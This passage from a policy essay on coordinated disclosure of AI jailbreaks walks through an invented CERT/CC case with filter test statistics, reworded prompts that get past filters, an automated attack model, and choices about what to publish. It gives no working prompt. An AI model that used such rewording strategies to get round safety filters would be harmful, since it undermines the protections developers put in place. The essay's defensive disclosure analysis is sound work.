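| 380 | 1.0% | 18% |

Fifty blocked attempts are therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop someone who keeps trying. The formula also covers only the prompt the tester used, and attackers will reword that prompt. In the invented case, CERT/CC asks the two outside testers who checked B's filter to check A's too.

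| Test of A's model (invented figures) | Attempts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, before the filter | 50 | 40 |
| Original prompt, with the filter | 50 | 0 |
| 20 reworded prompts, 20 attempts each | 400 | 12 |
| 20 new rewordings, after A revises the filter | 400 | 1 |

The third test gives a success rate of 3%, but 11 of the 12 harmful answers came from a single rewording, which worked more than half the time. An attacker who found that rewording wouldn't need the other 19, which were nearly useless. Testers should therefore report the highest success rate for any one prompt as well as the average. They write new prompts for the last test because A has seen the old ones and could have blocked just those. They also send 500 ordinary chemistry questions. The revised filter blocks nine of them, up from three, and A accepts the increase.

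Automated testing can make a filter look better than it is. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a specially trained model wrote the attacks on three leading models. The attacking model refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced fewer attacks and may have looked more resistant than it was. A tester should count only the attempts that reached the model being tested.

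### Choosing what to publish

Once the fixes have passed, the participants still have to decide how much of the finding to reveal, and they can decide separately about each part.

| Part of the finding | Who needs it | Main risk | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the weakness exists | Users, and companies that build on the models | Other people start looking for it | Publish when the embargo ends |
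| Which models it affects | The same people | Attackers go to the least protected model | Publish for all developers at once |
| The class of method | Other developers and researchers | A skilled attacker rebuilds it | Publish in general terms once filters stop reworded prompts |
| The full prompt | Developers testing their own models | Anyone can paste it into an old copy | Share with vetted people on request |
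| The harmful answers | Almost nobody | They stay dangerous after every fix | Don't publish |

Before releasing its November patches, PHP announced that critical fixes were coming and gave a half-hour window for their release, according to Paločková's *Alert* (2026), a notice from the Czech research network CESNET. It also disclosed that the critical flaws affected only unusual setups, but withheld the technical details until the release. This let administrators plan to be available while giving attackers little help in finding the flaws.

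### The argument over publishing exploits

Linux developers have argued for years about how much to publish and when. In 2022 they disagreed about whether publishing a fix makes the flaw public. Kernel developers often post a fix in public without mentioning that it concerns security, then expect everyone to stay quiet about the flaw for a while. The linux-distros mailing list normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is public (Solar Designer, 2022, *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*). Donenfeld (2022), a member of the kernel security team, sided mostly with the list, because people search the kernel's public changes for disguised fixes and trade what they find. But Donenfeld also understood colleagues who saw so many bugs that they didn't want a fuss about each one. The list eventually agreed to make exceptions for the kernel.

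In 2023 the argument turned to the rule Torvalds disliked, which required reporters who had shared an exploit with the list to publish it within seven days of the flaw becoming public. Solar Designer gave two reasons for keeping a rule like it. First, unpublished exploits in members' mailboxes make those members attractive targets, and if someone steals the exploits unnoticed, only attackers benefit. Second, distributions outside the list need exploits to test their own versions of a fix, and researchers use them to check other defences.

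Tarreau replied that the rule made reporters careful about what they shared. A reporter might have copied code from someone else's exploit, or might not have an employer's permission to publish it, but the code could still help the people writing the fix.

Openwall's current rules are a compromise. Reporters must publish enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw. Publishing the exploit is now usually optional, but Openwall encourages reporters to post it within 1 to 30 days, depending on how long others would need to write one. It also warns that anything sent to the list may become public after the flaw does. The administrators meant to publish all messages automatically after a delay, but they haven't set this up.

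The first of Solar Designer's reasons doesn't carry over well to jailbreaks. Publishing an exploit makes a stolen copy less valuable, and the exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch. Nobody can patch the downloaded copies of D's model, so publishing the prompt would give every attacker what a thief might have stolen. Deleting spare copies of the prompt would better protect the people who hold it. The second reason is stronger because a developer outside the embargo may need the prompt to test its own model, although it can get the prompt privately.

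Withholding an exploit doesn't stop everyone. In 2004, Stefan Esser found a PHP flaw related to the 2026 flaws and withheld the exploit because he considered the flaw too serious. According to Calif's *php2shell*, two companies that sold exploits later wrote their own and kept them private. Everyone else had only fakes designed to attack whoever ran them. Withholding the exploit probably kept it from many unskilled attackers, who are the people a weapons-related jailbreak would help most.

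### Waiting 30 days for the details

Anthropic's new policy sets a 30-day wait between a patch and the full technical details, whereas PHP published the details the same day as its October fixes. Administrators could use the details to work out how exposed they were, and attackers could have studied the fix even without them. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that supposed exploits were already appearing as the patches came out, though few turned out to be real. A wait helps most when the patch reveals little about the attack and users install it quickly.

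A fixed wait suits jailbreaks less well. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the developer can describe the method in general terms as soon as the filter passes its tests. If an open-weight model is affected, 30 days is too short a wait before publishing the prompt itself, because old copies of the model will still be vulnerable. The decision to publish the prompt should depend on whether it still works on a model people can get, and on how much the answers would help them.

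### Publishing in tiers, and proving what was held back

Some researchers already publish part of their material and restrict the rest. Schwarz released the test protocol, the scoring rules and edited prompts, but shared full transcripts only with the affected companies and reviewers who agreed to keep them confidential. In the published examples, placeholders replace details such as file locations but leave the order of the steps intact. That may be safe enough for some computer code, but in weapons instructions the order itself may be the dangerous part.

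Owiredu-Ashley published code, logs and scores, but withheld the attack prompts and two of the five harmful goals. Researchers can ask for the prompts. The paper also lists the model that wrote the attacks among the released tools. This weakens the protection considerably, because anyone who has the model can generate more attack prompts. Owiredu-Ashley told no developer before publishing because the general approaches were already well known. But if the exact wording was useful enough to withhold from attackers, developers would have wanted it too. Mukhopadhyay, by contrast, notified developers about the image-generator jailbreaks and then released the prompts.

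Readers can't check a claim that rests on withheld evidence. Schwarz's partial solution is a cryptographic commitment, which lets someone prove later that a file hasn't changed. One simple version works like this:

1. The researcher adds a long random string, *r*, to the secret file, *m*.
2. A standard program computes a short fingerprint, *H(r, m)*. Changing one letter of the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file.
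3. The researcher publishes the fingerprint and keeps *r* and *m* private.
4. Later, an auditor receives *r* and *m*, computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the published one.

A jailbreak prompt can be short enough to guess. Without the random string, someone who guessed the prompt could confirm it by computing the fingerprint.

Schwarz offers the commitment to reviewers and affected companies. Publishing it more widely would let a researcher establish the date of a discovery without revealing it, which removes one reason to publish quickly. But a commitment shows only that the file existed by that date and hasn't changed since. The results in it could still be wrong, or the researcher could have left out the failed attempts.

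### Publication starts new searches

PHP disclosed another serious flaw on October 23, two days after its emergency release. The flaw required an unusual combination of settings and application code, and Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the Foundation didn't expect to see it in practical use. PHP left the patch for its next routine release, on November 19, and told administrators to turn off one feature in the meantime. Many had already done so because of the first flaws, and Muncaster (2026), in *PHP Publishes Mitigation Advice for New RCE Flaw*, quotes PHP's advice to them: "keep it in place and no further action is needed."

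Publishing four weeks before a patch was sensible here because few sites were exposed and their owners could protect themselves immediately. It also spared administrators a second emergency in the same week.

Somebody may have found this flaw before October 21, so the two-day gap doesn't prove that the announcement led to the discovery. But every researcher and attacker can learn from an announcement where a serious mistake has just turned up, and similar mistakes are often nearby. The incomplete fix and the other flaws patched in November fit that pattern. After a jailbreak is announced, people will try to get past the new filters, so the coordinator should keep the testers and developers available for several weeks. If someone finds a variation that needs secrecy, a good approach is to copy Openwall's rule for follow-up problems, which is to start a new embargo with its own end date.

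### Figures worth publishing

A few famous cases aren't enough for the public to judge whether embargoes work. A coordinator or developer could publish these figures every year without describing any method.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Reports | Valid, duplicate and rejected reports separately |
| Severity | Number at each level of a published scale |
| Time to fix | From receiving the method to passing an outside test; median and longest |
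| Leaks | Number, cause and how early each embargo ended |
| Unfixed weaknesses | Number, severity and age, including those in open-weight models |

The time to fix should be measured up to the outside test, because otherwise a developer could improve its figure by quickly installing a bad filter. Rejected reports also matter because they take up time and because a developer could hide a problem by rejecting too many. PHP's security team already discloses both its published flaws and the much larger number of reports it closed.

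These figures are easy to misread, because a developer with many reports may simply be easier to report to than its rivals. If a year has only two or three cases, readers could also use the figures to identify a researcher who wants to stay anonymous, so a coordinator might combine several years.

Anthropic plans to publish a dashboard of overdue flaws that it reported to other people's projects. AI developers could do the same for jailbreaks of their own models that they haven't blocked on time, giving only each one's severity and the number of days since it was reported.

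### Publishing the worked case

By the morning of day 21 in the invented case, the outside testers have approved the filters at A, B and C. CERT/CC gives each developer only its own results. It then checks D's five hosts with the harmless test requests that came with their filter, and finds that one host has installed the filter on only half its servers. That host finishes the installation at 13:00, and CERT/CC moves the announcement from noon to 15:00.

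D wants the notice to say that all four developers have addressed the problem. The researcher objects that readers would think the old copies were safe. CERT/CC agrees with the researcher, so the notice says that already downloaded copies of D's model remain vulnerable and that D can't repair them. It tells companies that run the model to ask D for the filter. D complains that this advertises its old model to attackers. It does to some extent, but companies D has never heard of are probably building on the model, and the notice is the only way to reach them.

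The notice names all four developers and describes the method as a new combination of known techniques. Forum users had already guessed this. One host receives the filter that afternoon because it has a legal duty to report weaknesses, and the notice discloses that this host needs another day to install it. The notice leaves out the prompt and the answers, and gives a date one year away when CERT/CC, the researcher and the developers will review that decision. The researcher adds a fingerprint of the full test records.

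Seventeen people have the prompt. The researcher, one person at CERT/CC and one at each developer keep it to test future models, and the other eleven delete their copies. A month later, CERT/CC publishes its record of who knew and when, including the label in C's refusal message that ended the embargo a week early.

Nine days after the announcement, a student reports a related prompt that gets past C's filter in 6 of 50 attempts. The prompt fails on A's and B's models, so CERT/CC opens a new embargo with C and sets a new date. D releases its safer model in the tenth week. The new model refuses the original prompt in all 380 attempts. The old one still answers it, so CERT/CC leaves the warning about downloaded copies in place.
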